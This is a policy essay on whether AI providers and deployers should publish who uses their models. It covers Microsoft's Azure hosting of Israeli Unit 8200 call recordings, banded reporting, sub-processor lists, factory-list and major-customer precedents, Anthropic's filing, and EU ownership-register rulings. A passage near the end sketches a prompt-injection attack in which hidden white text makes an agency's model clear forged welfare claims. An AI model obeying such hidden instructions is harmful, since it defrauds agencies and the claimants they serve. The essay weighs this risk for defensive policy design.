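On 6 August 2025, The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* reported that Israel's Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate, customised area of Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. The joint investigation with +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call cited leaked Microsoft files and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. Three sources from the unit said the system had helped officers prepare air strikes. Several sources insisted that it had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis.

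The files suggested that in July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland. The Guardian equates the Dutch figure with about 200 million hours of audio, or 57.5 megabytes an hour, which is roughly the quality of a music download. Phone recordings can take up a tenth of that, so the same space could hold two billion hours of calls, or satellite images and no calls at all. The figure became evidence of mass surveillance only because people who knew the system explained what the data was.

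Accounts differ on how much Microsoft's staff knew. According to The Guardian, documents suggest that Microsoft's engineers understood the data would include raw intelligence such as audio files. In +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an intelligence source said that executives at the Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed the purpose, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio. Microsoft replied that it had "no information" about the kind of data stored and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's later findings.

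### What Microsoft's own records showed

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the allegations. The investigators did not open any of the ministry's files. Microsoft's president told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that they worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and other business records (Smith, 2025). On 25 September he announced that these records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

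Microsoft therefore knew from its records who the customer was, which services it bought, how much it used and in which country. The records did not show that the stored files were phone calls, and Microsoft would not look at the files. The Guardian's sources said that they were, and described what officers did with the recordings. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

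Microsoft also invited the customer, the ministry, to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports the invitation but no answer.

Microsoft would have had records of the Dutch storage in May, when it reported no evidence of a violation. It probably needed a more precise question to reach its second finding, but it did not need to read any content. A storage bill shows little about whether Azure has harmed anyone in Gaza, but it can help show whether a surveillance unit keeps huge archives in the Netherlands. If Microsoft had published the customer's name, the service and the region, outsiders could have asked about those archives earlier.

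### Developments since the cut-off

Unit 8200 apparently moved its archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, before Microsoft made its decision. Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military* quotes a later Guardian report of the move, which put the archive at as much as 8,000 terabytes. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that by May 2026 Israeli defence units had transferred much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. It adds that both companies are believed to have contracts that make it difficult for them to drop the ministry. A disclosure rule that applied to only one supplier could likewise lead customers to move to another.

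Globes also reports that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after headquarters investigated whether local managers had been open about how the ministry used Azure. Microsoft declined to respond to the report. If it is accurate, the Israeli office may have known things that headquarters did not. A law requiring suppliers to disclose what they know would have to cover what their subsidiaries know too, or companies could avoid disclosing awkward facts by keeping them from headquarters.

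Microsoft announced the end of its inquiry on 4 June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). The inquiry's factual findings had not changed since September. The company is strengthening its reviews before it signs national security contracts and re-examining how it oversees staff who hold foreign security clearances. An employee with such a clearance might learn what an account is used for but be forbidden to tell head office.

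Microsoft did not promise to publish anything about individual customers. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* noted that nobody had examined the contents of the data and that the summary omitted the staff departures. In May, the digital rights group EFF had complained that Microsoft had not said exactly which services it suspended, and the summary does not list them either.

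European regulators may learn more, since they can demand answers. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties sent internal Microsoft files to Ireland's data protection regulator in December 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing*. Agence France-Presse reported in *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) that the regulator had confirmed it was assessing the complaint.

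The latest dispute is about Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit family. On 7 December 2026 campaigners asked the Dutch regulator to investigate Microsoft for hosting parts of the app, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. They cited internal technical logs from a whistleblower. The Irish regulator was already waiting for Microsoft to answer questions about components of the app in Irish data centres.

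Microsoft told Anadolu that it does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons". Customers have good reason to want that promise, but the Palestinians in the recordings also have a privacy interest, and they have no contract with Microsoft.

### What a supplier learns without reading content

A cloud company has to measure its customers' usage to bill them. In the welfare example, the software firm's tool sends each benefit claim to a language model. The request names the model, goes to a data centre in a particular region, and includes a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the firm's account. The supplier's machines check the key, run the model and count the tokens, the fragments of words by which providers usually charge. They record the account, model, region, time and number of tokens. The supplier can delete the claim and keep this record.

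Such records can suggest what kind of work a customer is doing. Suppose the firm's account sends 3,000 requests of about two pages each every weekday morning, and each gets a one-word answer. An employee of the supplier could reasonably guess that the firm is sorting documents, but she could not tell whether they were benefit claims, insurance claims or job applications without reading some of them or asking the firm. Even reading them would not show her what officials do after the model answers "suspect".

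A cloud company may be unable to read the files it stores, because a customer can encrypt them before uploading and keep the only key. The company then knows little more than their size. A language model or transcription tool, however, normally needs readable input, so the supplier's machines handle the text or audio at least briefly, although some specialised hardware can shield it from the operator. When an AI supplier says it cannot see customers' data, it usually means that it has promised not to look or has arranged not to keep the data.

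One intermediate option is for a supplier to run automated checks on the text without any employee reading it, as AWS does on Bedrock. Another is to record settings, such as the languages a customer translates between, and discard the words. A surveillance agency that translates enormous volumes of Arabic speech into Hebrew would stand out in such records, but the supplier could not tell from them whether the agency had a court's permission.

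### Direct access, resale and isolated networks

The same facts exist on every route to a model, but different companies hold them.

| Fact | Direct interface | Through a reseller | Customer's isolated network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's name | Provider | Reseller, and the provider if the reseller passes it on | Whoever sold the system |
| Model or service | Provider | Reseller, and the provider as part of its sales | Whoever sold the system |
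| Volume of use | Provider, as it happens | Reseller for each customer; the provider may see only totals | Customer, unless the contract requires reports |
| Region | Provider | Reseller | Customer, and any supplier's staff who work on site |
| Content | Passes through the provider's machines | Passes through the machines of whichever company hosts the model | Stays with the customer |
| Purpose | Customer's statement or content review | Customer's statement or content review | Customer's statement, or what on-site staff learn |

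The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) bought GPT-4 through Azure, so Microsoft held the account. OpenAI told +972 that it "does not have a partnership with the IDF". That could be true even though GPT-4 made up about a quarter of the ministry's AI consumption. OpenAI did not answer +972's questions about what it knew of the IDF's use.

About a third of the purchases in the leaked records were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet. A supplier cannot monitor these from outside, as Anthropic said of Claude on classified American networks. The supplier still has the invoices, and it may have staff on site. Between October 2023 and June 2024 the ministry paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of Microsoft's engineering support. Engineers who help build a system will often learn what it is for, even if their employer never sees the data.

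Microsoft could have published an entry, based on its invoices alone, stating that Israel's Defence Ministry buys cloud storage, translation and GPT-4, partly for isolated systems. Its May statement disclosed much of this, naming the ministry as a customer for software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. Its confidentiality commitments did not prevent it from naming a military customer during a war, at least once employees and the press were demanding answers. But Microsoft would have needed the customer's help to state reliably what the services were used for.

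### How bands hide exact numbers

A supplier may also want to hide how much a customer uses, since a sudden rise could reveal preparations for an attack. Technology companies already publish some sensitive figures as ranges in their reports on government requests for customers' data. They can usually give exact numbers by country for ordinary police requests, but the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 permits only ranges for secret US national security orders, such as the FBI's national security letters.

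Companies can choose among several formats, and those with narrower bands reveal less in other ways. The widest bands cover 1,000 orders, and that format separates orders by type. The narrowest cover 100, but that format combines all types into one annual total, which companies can publish only after a year's delay.

Suppose a company that reports in bands of 250 receives 240 orders in one half-year and 260 in the next. It reports 0–249 and then 250–499, and readers may think the number has doubled. If it receives 490 orders in the following half-year, it reports 250–499 again, and readers see no change. The lowest band includes zero, so a company with no orders publishes the same range as a company with 200. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact figures, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023.

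An AI provider that reported having 0–99 defence ministries as customers would tell the public almost nothing. The report would be more informative if the provider named the customer and the service and put only the volume in a band, such as one to ten million pages of translation a month. If each band were ten times as wide as the one before, a 64-fold increase like the one in +972's records would move the customer up one or two bands. The provider could delay publication by a year so that an enemy learned of the increase too late to use it.

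### Lists of subcontractors

European data protection law has led many software companies to publicly name their AI suppliers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The welfare agency is the controller and the software firm is its processor. If the firm sends claims to a model run by another company, that company normally becomes a sub-processor.

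Under Article 28, the firm needs the agency's written authorisation before it brings in a sub-processor. The authorisation can be general, but then the firm must tell the agency about any planned change so that the agency can object. The article does not require the firm to publish the names of its sub-processors, but a firm with thousands of customers finds it easier to keep a list on its website than to write to each of them. Such lists commonly give each sub-processor's name, task and location.

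A claimant who knew which firm made the sorting tool could look up the firm's list of sub-processors and perhaps find the company that runs the model. She would first have to get the firm's name from the agency or a public register, because the list would not include the agency. The firm might also list only the cloud marketplace, if the model runs there and its developer never receives the data. If the firm ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would have no sub-processor to list. The GDPR does not cover uses for national security.

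Through these lists, many integrators already name their AI supplier in public, as the operators of registered apps in China must. A provider's register would name customers instead, but a researcher could produce a partial customer list for each provider, without its help, by collecting the lists of several thousand software firms and sorting them by AI supplier.

### The American proposal to verify foreign cloud customers

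In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud companies, mainly because foreign hackers had been renting American servers under false names. The companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their ultimate owners, and record their names, addresses, payment methods and IP addresses. They would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers ran similar checks, and tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist in cyberattacks.

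The public would have seen none of this. Cloud companies and resellers would have kept the identity records themselves. Each year the cloud companies would have certified to the department that their checks met the rules, and officials could have inspected a company's compliance. The department would have routinely received customers' names only in the reports on AI training.

The department accepted comments until 29 April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, so the proposed requirements were not binding. President Trump then revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021.

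Even a final rule would have missed many deployers. It covered services on which customers can run software they choose, so a customer who only sent text to a hosted model would probably have fallen outside it. American customers were exempt. The identity checks did not cover what a customer planned to do, except where AI training was involved. They would have helped against a hacker with a stolen credit card, but not with Unit 8200, because Microsoft already knew who the unit was when its commander visited Microsoft's headquarters in 2021.

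## Factory lists and major-customer reports: does naming trading partners harm competition?

The American cloud proposal would have collected customers' names without publishing them. Companies often object that publication would lose them business. Two older practices offer a test of that claim. Clothing brands have published lists of their factories for two decades, and publicly traded American companies have reported on their largest customers since the 1970s.

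### What rivals could learn from a customer list

If a provider published a software firm's name, the firm's claim-sorting tool and the date the firm became a customer, a rival's sales staff could call the firm and offer a cheaper model. Any loss would fall on the provider, and the software firm might even gain by using the rival's offer to negotiate a discount.

Deployers and integrators worry more that their own competitors will learn their plans. If a supermarket chain appeared on the list as using a model to set prices, other chains would know what it was working on, perhaps before it had changed any prices. The purpose and date reveal much more than the name alone, because half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. A welfare agency has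 no competitors, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

Contracts can also prevent a provider from publishing customers' names if it has promised them confidentiality, which was one of IBM's reasons for not disclosing this information in the transparency index. But confidentiality clauses usually allow any disclosure the law requires, so they are a much bigger obstacle to voluntary disclosure than to a legal mandate. Providers can also write different clauses into new contracts.

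Companies may also claim that the list is a trade secret. In American law, information generally qualifies if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A customer list can meet that test, especially if it includes prices and contacts, but a name that the provider has already used in an advertisement can't. A government that forces companies to publish real trade secrets may have to compensate them, because the US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A company that hands over information knowing that the government may publish it has a much weaker claim, so a law covering only future contracts would be safer than one that also covered old ones.

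### Factory lists in the clothing industry

Clothing brands used to make the same objection to naming their suppliers. In the late 1990s, American students campaigning against sweatshops asked the companies that made clothes with university logos where their factories were, and the companies answered that the locations were trade secrets. Nike first disclosed the factories that made its university clothing, and in April 2005 it published the names and addresses of more than 700 factories that made its products. Levi Strauss published its own list the same year.

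In 2016 nine labour and human rights organisations drew up the Transparency Pledge, a minimum standard for factory lists. It asks brands to publish each factory's name, address, parent company, type of product and approximate number of workers, and to update the list twice a year. In *Follow the Thread* (2017), Human Rights Watch and its partners reported that 17 of the 72 companies they approached would meet the full standard. By 2023, 52 per cent of the 250 large brands in Fashion Revolution's *Fashion Transparency Index* published lists of the factories that assemble their clothes.

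The brands' fear had some basis. A rival that knows which factory makes a good running shoe can place orders there and compete for the same machines. Little of this seems to have happened, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Nike has kept publishing its list, and competitors have chosen to do the same, which they probably wouldn't have done if publishing were ruinous. But brands that expected serious losses could decline to publish, so the volunteers' experience may understate the harm to the rest. David Doorey's *The Transparent Supply Chain* (2011) traces how Nike and Levi Strauss went from resisting publication to publishing their lists, but a history of two companies can't show how much publication would harm a typical brand.

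The lists also revealed less to rivals than the brands had claimed. Many factories work for several brands at once, and American import records, sold through commercial databases, already linked many foreign factories to their buyers.

Campaigners saw the value of factory lists after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. They had to search the rubble for labels to find out which brands had bought clothes from the factories inside. With a published list, workers can find out which brands buy from their factory and warn them about dangers such as a locked fire exit before a disaster happens.

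It is harder to say whether lists improve conditions on average. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse, in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), found that campaigns in Indonesia in the 1990s, before Nike published its list, led to large wage rises at the targeted factories. They found no significant loss of jobs overall, though smaller plants became more likely to close. Guoman She (2022) found that suppliers' human rights performance improved under a Californian law that makes large companies describe how they check their supply chains for forced labour. The law doesn't require companies to name factories. Both studies suggest that outside pressure can work, but neither isolates the effect of publishing a factory list. Lists also omit workshops that factories subcontract to without telling the brand.

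The main difficulty in applying this comparison to AI is that clothing brands name their suppliers, while AI providers would be naming their customers. A software firm that lists its AI supplier among its sub-processors is doing what the clothing brands do. A provider that named its customers would be more like a factory publishing the brands it sews for. That list would help rivals find buyers, whereas Nike's might help them find a supplier. The clothing industry's experience therefore supports disclosure by integrators and deployers better than disclosure by providers.

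### The 10 per cent rule

In American financial reporting, suppliers disclose information about their customers, as AI model providers would if they published who deploys their systems. Accounting rules require companies with publicly traded shares to disclose how much revenue came from each customer that provides 10 per cent or more of the total, and which part of the business earned it, but the companies don't have to name the customer.

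For decades, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, had a separate rule that required a company to name any customer whose loss would seriously damage the business. In 2020 the SEC replaced that rule with a more general requirement to describe when a business depends heavily on particular customers. A company can now often write "Customer A" instead of the name. The accounting rules also treat the whole federal government as one customer, so a company that sold to ICE, NASA and the Pentagon could report them as a single buyer.

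Because the threshold is a share of revenue, a small company may have to report a customer that pays far less than one a large company can leave out. If the software firm is publicly traded and earns $8 million a year, of which the welfare agency pays $1.2 million, the agency accounts for 15 per cent of revenue and the firm must report it, though not necessarily by name. An AI provider might earn $20 billion from 5,000 customers, the largest of which is a bank that pays $1.8 billion. The bank pays 1,500 times as much as the agency but accounts for only 9 per cent of the provider's revenue, so the provider has no major customer to report.

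Even a customer far above the threshold can stay anonymous. SpaceX, which rents computing power to AI companies, reported in October 2026 that "Customer B" provided 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter. Bloomberg then identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*).

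*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX named Anthropic in its June prospectus, along with a price of $1.25 billion a month, and stopped using the name only in later filings. Leaving the name out by then can't have protected much. When Anthropic described the deal in October, it had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was ready, so naming the customer and publishing the price hadn't stopped SpaceX from selling it more. However, computing power was scarce, and a supplier with plenty of competitors might have fared worse.

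### Which companies hide their customers' names

Ellis, Fee and Thomas (2012), in *Proprietary Costs and the Disclosure of Information About Customers*, used disclosures from these reports between 1976 and 2006 to study why companies keep customers anonymous. They describe a trade-off for managers, since investors value information about customers but competitors can use it too. If managers withhold names mainly to keep them from competitors, withholding should be more common in firms whose rivals would gain most. They found robust evidence that concern about helping competitors influences managers' decisions.

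Companies in one study's sample left 28 per cent of their major customers unnamed. A later study, *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity*, repeats that figure and points out that withholding a name doesn't necessarily break the reporting rules. It also explains that the name usually comes with financial details, so a rival who can link a customer to one line of business in one region may be able to estimate how profitable that line is.

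*Trade secrets law and corporate disclosure* comes closer to showing cause and effect. American state courts adopted the "inevitable disclosure doctrine" at different times. The doctrine lets a court stop an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would make it practically impossible not to use the old employer's secrets. When departing staff are less likely to take customers' names with them, publishing those names gives rivals information they would struggle to get elsewhere. Companies responded by disclosing less about who their customers were. The effect was stronger in industries that new competitors could easily enter, and among firms that relied less on outside finance and so had less need to satisfy investors.

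This is good evidence that the objection is sincere. Hiding a customer's name makes investors less certain about the business, and managers seem more willing to accept that uncertainty when competitors pose a greater threat. But these studies measure what managers chose to publish, and managers can overestimate a danger. The studies don't show how many customers companies lost after publishing customers' names.

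Some managers may have reasons other than competition to withhold customers' names. *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity* notes that names inform outside monitors as well as competitors, so a manager whose business depends heavily on a shaky customer might prefer to keep that customer's name private. A deployer register could leave out the most useful commercial details, such as what each deployer pays.

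### Customer concentration in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October, applying to list its shares on Nasdaq. The company's customer figures show how quickly a provider can outgrow the 10 per cent rule. The table combines reports on the draft and public versions of the filing with *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

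| | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Payments needed to reach 10% | $460 million | $3.3 billion |
| Customers above 10% | Two, at 12% each | None |

The two customers of 2025 each paid about $550 million that year. Either could have paid six times as much in the first nine months of 2026 and still stayed below the threshold for separate disclosure. The five largest customers together provided about 25 per cent of revenue in those months, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each, and the rule didn't require a separate figure for any of them.

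Fried reports that Anthropic published totals showing that nearly 2,000 customers pay it at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. Even a list naming all of these customers might leave out the welfare agency's software supplier.

According to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, Reuters reported on the two large customers of 2025 from a draft of the filing but did not name them. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, recalls that some investors had guessed they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and stresses that this remains a guess. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* cites a VentureBeat report that presented the same two names as fact.

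If the guess is right, anonymity gave Anthropic little protection against poaching. GitHub had announced in 2024 that it was adding Claude to Copilot, and Cursor had spoken publicly about its partnership with Anthropic. Both products also offer models from Anthropic's competitors, as 程 notes, so those competitors already had these customers. But rivals couldn't learn from public sources how much each customer spent.

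Some of Anthropic's rivals know much more than that. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Fried describes as investors, suppliers and competitors all at once. Google has an account for every customer that buys Claude on Google Cloud, where it also sells its own Gemini models. Contracts or internal rules may keep those records from Google's sales staff, but Anthropic has accepted this risk for nearly half its revenue. A published list would mainly inform competitors that don't run a marketplace for Claude, such as OpenAI.

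However, Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes its own suppliers for years ahead, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A rival with a list of those customers could therefore do real damage quickly by offering them a good discount. Anthropic has been moving business customers to multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, in exchange for lower prices, which would reduce this risk.

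Integrators may have more to fear from their provider than from a published list. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic didn't need a public register to know that Spellbook was in that market.

Anthropic also estimated in the filing that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or other terms. Some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a company queries a model a huge number of times to train another. Outsiders can't check this, because the total doesn't show who the customers were or which rules they broke. Confidentiality is harder to defend for these customers, because breaking the contract weakens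 their claim to its protection, although Anthropic would need to be sure of its facts before accusing anyone by name.

In its filing, Anthropic names many of the companies it buys from, hosts with or takes money from. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared an amended version with those companies' own filings and counted 18 relationships. Anthropic had named the other company in 12 of them, the other company had named Anthropic in eight, and each had named the other in only four. For example, Akamai reported that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it, but Anthropic didn't mention Akamai.

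### The list of OpenAI's largest customers

In October 2025 a table of 30 companies circulated online as the customers that had each processed more than a trillion tokens with OpenAI's models. It included Salesforce, Shopify, Canva and HubSpot. The list looks like the test this debate needs, because observers can see how rivals respond once a provider's biggest customers are named.

The table's origin makes it less useful. HackerNoon's *Who's Used One Trillion Plus OpenAI Tokens?* traces it to a slide at an OpenAI event, from which someone had extrapolated. The image that spread on X was ordered by the surnames of the companies' representatives. OpenAI therefore seems to have shown at least part of the information itself, but other people turned it into a table of companies. Kostov (2025), in *OpenAI's top 30 customers (not verified)*, warned two weeks after the event that OpenAI had not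 confirmed the table. The companies may well be correct, but the table is not an official customer list.

Readers treated the list as market research. Kostov noticed that most of the companies made tools for software developers, with a few in health and education. Analytics India Magazine concluded that very heavy use mostly requires millions of users, though some small teams had also made the list. It also saw a threat to start-ups that build on OpenAI's models, but that threat came from their supplier, as in Spellbook's case. It was AgentKit, a product for building AI agents that OpenAI had launched at the same event.

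There is no well-documented case of a company leaving OpenAI, or losing ground to a competitor, because its name was in the table. This is weak evidence that the list was harmless, because sales calls leave no public trace and customers that switch rarely explain why. Many of the companies also advertise their AI features, so competitors may have learned little from the table beyond the scale of use. OpenAI was still willing to publicise its customers two months later, when it published *One in a million* (2025), a page celebrating a selection of them. The title refers to OpenAI's total of more than one million customers, of which the 30 companies in the table were about 0.003 per cent.

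### What competition authorities would gain or lose

If a rival wins the software firm's business with a lower price, the provider is worse off, but a competition authority would see this as healthy competition. The authority would worry more about providers using each other's lists to avoid competing.

Only a few companies sell the most capable models. If each could see the others' customers, they could tacitly agree not to pursue them, and a public list would soon expose any company that broke the agreement. Transparency appears to have backfired in Denmark after the competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete in 1993. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, probably because sellers could now see when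 a competitor gave a discount.

The Danish figures were prices, which an AI register wouldn't need. Names and purposes give providers less to coordinate on, and publishing them several months late would make the list less useful for spotting a recent defection. Some risk of collusion remains, particularly for government contracts, where a few providers may bid against one another repeatedly.

The authorities would gain only modestly from a public list, because they can already demand records in private. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company to provide information about their investments and partnerships. A public list would mainly help other people report problems to the authorities. For instance, a hospital association might notice that nearly all its members' software depended on one provider, and complain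 when that provider raised its prices.

Publication would also affect large and small providers differently. If a law covered all providers, a new company could see whom OpenAI and Anthropic supply and make those customers an offer. But a start-up with ten customers would expose its entire business to competitors that could afford to undercut it for years. Legislators could exempt small providers from publishing customer names but still require public bodies to report the systems they buy from those providers.

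## Company ownership registers: privacy, security and the limits courts set on publication

Publishing a provider's customer list might invade someone's privacy or help an attacker, even if the provider loses no business. The European Union faced both objections after it opened its registers of company owners to everyone in 2018. Its highest court ruled in 2022 that this went too far, but much of the court's reasoning is about protecting people rather than companies.

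### What the EU required in 2018

The registers cover beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Suppose a company in Cyprus owns a Luxembourg company, which owns an office block in Paris. The French land records list only the Luxembourg company. A beneficial ownership register lists the person who ultimately owns or controls both companies, who could be a minister's brother, for example.

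Before 2018, EU law opened company ownership registers to authorities, to banks checking their customers, and to anyone who could show a "legitimate interest". An amendment that year extended access to the public, who could see at least the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, and the nature and size of the stake.

Legislators argued in the directive's preamble that public access would let journalists and campaigners scrutinise the data, and that owners would worry more about their reputations. The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes the preamble in *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022). Governments could require people to register and pay a fee to see the data. They could also hide an owner's details in exceptional circumstances, if publicity would create a disproportionate risk of kidnapping, blackmail or similar harm.

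Journalists made good use of the open registers. For OpenLux, an investigation published in 2021, Le Monde and partner newsrooms copied Luxembourg's register in bulk so that they could search for every company belonging to a given person.

### Why the Court of Justice struck it down

The owner of a property company, identified in court as WM, had asked Luxembourg's registry to hide his details. He said his work took him to unstable countries where criminals might kidnap him. Another company, Sovim, made a similar request about its owner. The registry refused both requests, and a Luxembourg court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the rule was valid. On 22 November 2022, the Court of Justice declared the rule invalid.

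The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that fighting money laundering can justify even serious interference with privacy, and that public access helps, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20* (2022). But public access meant that an unlimited number of strangers could learn about an owner's finances, then keep the data and pass it on. The older rule on legitimate interest interfered much less, and the judges did not think the extra benefit of opening the registers to everyone justified the greater interference.

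The European Commission had defended the change partly by arguing that "legitimate interest" is hard to define. The court answered that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access. It also found that the directive did not define clearly enough which data the public could see, and that optional registration and exemptions gave owners too little protection.

The court held that the press and civil society organisations connected with the fight against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data, so the ruling did not exclude journalists. Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0* quotes the passage.

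### How much of the ruling would protect a deployer?

The court relied on the rights to respect for private life and protection of personal data in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The legal journal eucrim explains that these rights applied because the registers contain information on identified individuals. A supermarket chain has no private life in this sense, and an entry showing that it uses a model to screen job applicants reveals nothing about any person's wealth.

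An earlier case, *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), is closer to a deployer register. EU rules required governments to publish the name of everyone who received farm subsidies and the amount they received. The court struck down the requirement for individuals but upheld it for companies, which can invoke the rights to privacy and data protection only if their official name identifies a person. A bank that challenged a deployer register on privacy grounds would probably lose for the same reason.

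Some deployers are individuals, such as a doctor who practises alone under her own name. A register could leave them out by covering only organisations above a certain size, and it could omit employees' names. The EU's AI database will include the name of the person who submits each entry, which helps the public very little.

Companies can still invoke other rights in Europe, including the freedom to conduct a business, and a court would again ask whether narrower access would serve the purpose as well. Legislators would therefore need a reason for publishing each item instead of giving it only to a regulator. They have a strong reason to publish the agency's name and the purpose of its tool, since the woman waiting for housing support cannot contest a system she has never heard of. They should also specify which items the register contains, because the court objected that the 2018 directive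 let governments publish more than the minimum.

### What journalists lost and regained

Luxembourg and the Netherlands quickly restricted access. In Germany, according to Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers*, reporters had to justify each request, provide evidence of their professional role, and then wait between 24 hours and several weeks. They could confirm who owned a company they already suspected, but they could not repeat OpenLux because they had to know which company to ask about.

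A 2024 directive is meant to make access easier. Anyone who can demonstrate a legitimate interest in combating money laundering may consult the registers under the European Union's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024). Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* says that journalists and campaigners who work on the subject will be able to search directly once a registry has accepted them, instead of proving their interest every time. It found that only France and Spain already gave such general access, while most countries decided case by case. Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) considers the new framework stronger overall, because it also tightens verification and connects national registers.

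Governments have been slow to apply it. Law360 (2025) reported in September that 11 countries had not confirmed meeting an early deadline. Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025) reported the same month that Ireland had refused access. Czechia closed its public register completely in December 2025 while it prepared the new procedures, according to Kyckr, a company that sells ownership data.

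The results also differ by country. Maltese journalists gained access under rules of July 2025, but they must apply in writing and declare their legal basis, BusinessNow.mt reports. Stricter rules took effect in Italy in January 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Estonia restricted access to authorised users on 10 July 2026, according to the e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026*. That day was also the deadline for countries to give journalists and campaigners access. The Commission has since said that it may open cases against countries that missed the deadline, Boffa reports in *EU Commission may open new cases against states lagging on registry access*.

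Four years after the ruling, a reporter's access still depends on which country she asks. If legislators opened a deployer register only to people with a legitimate interest, they could expect similar delays. They would also have to decide whether the claimant qualifies, since she is neither a journalist nor a campaigner.

### How a deployer register could help an attacker

Naming the model a deployer uses may expose the deployer to attack, even if it has no right to privacy. For example, a fraudster might discover that a certain sentence, hidden in white text in a letter, makes one company's model mark any document as routine, a kind of attack called prompt injection. If a register named the model behind each tool, he could look up every welfare agency that depends on that model and send his forged claims there. Without the register, he would have to try many agencies blindly, and one of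 them might catch him.

A researcher who found the flaw first could use the same register to warn the agencies. Publication therefore helps whoever acts first, and it puts agencies that are slow to fix their software at greater risk. Legislators could reduce that risk by making the model developer's name public but giving the exact version only to regulators, who would pass on warnings.

Some government uses of AI are sensitive even when the system has no technical flaw. If an intelligence service bought translation for a particular language and the register named the language, a foreign government would learn that the service was listening. A complete list would also save an enemy the work of collecting the same facts from many websites.

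Many of the facts a register would contain are already public. Providers advertise their customers, governments publish contracts, and software firms list the AI companies that process their data. A register would add little risk for organisations that these sources already name, but more for a power company that has never publicly mentioned its AI supplier.

Customers' names have become public even for models with restricted access. Fortune (2026) named Microsoft and Apple among about 40 companies that Anthropic allowed to use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills. An unauthorised group gained access to the model in an incident linked to a data breach at another company, Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report that the group got in through a supplier's systems. Keeping the customers' names secret would not have blocked access by that route.

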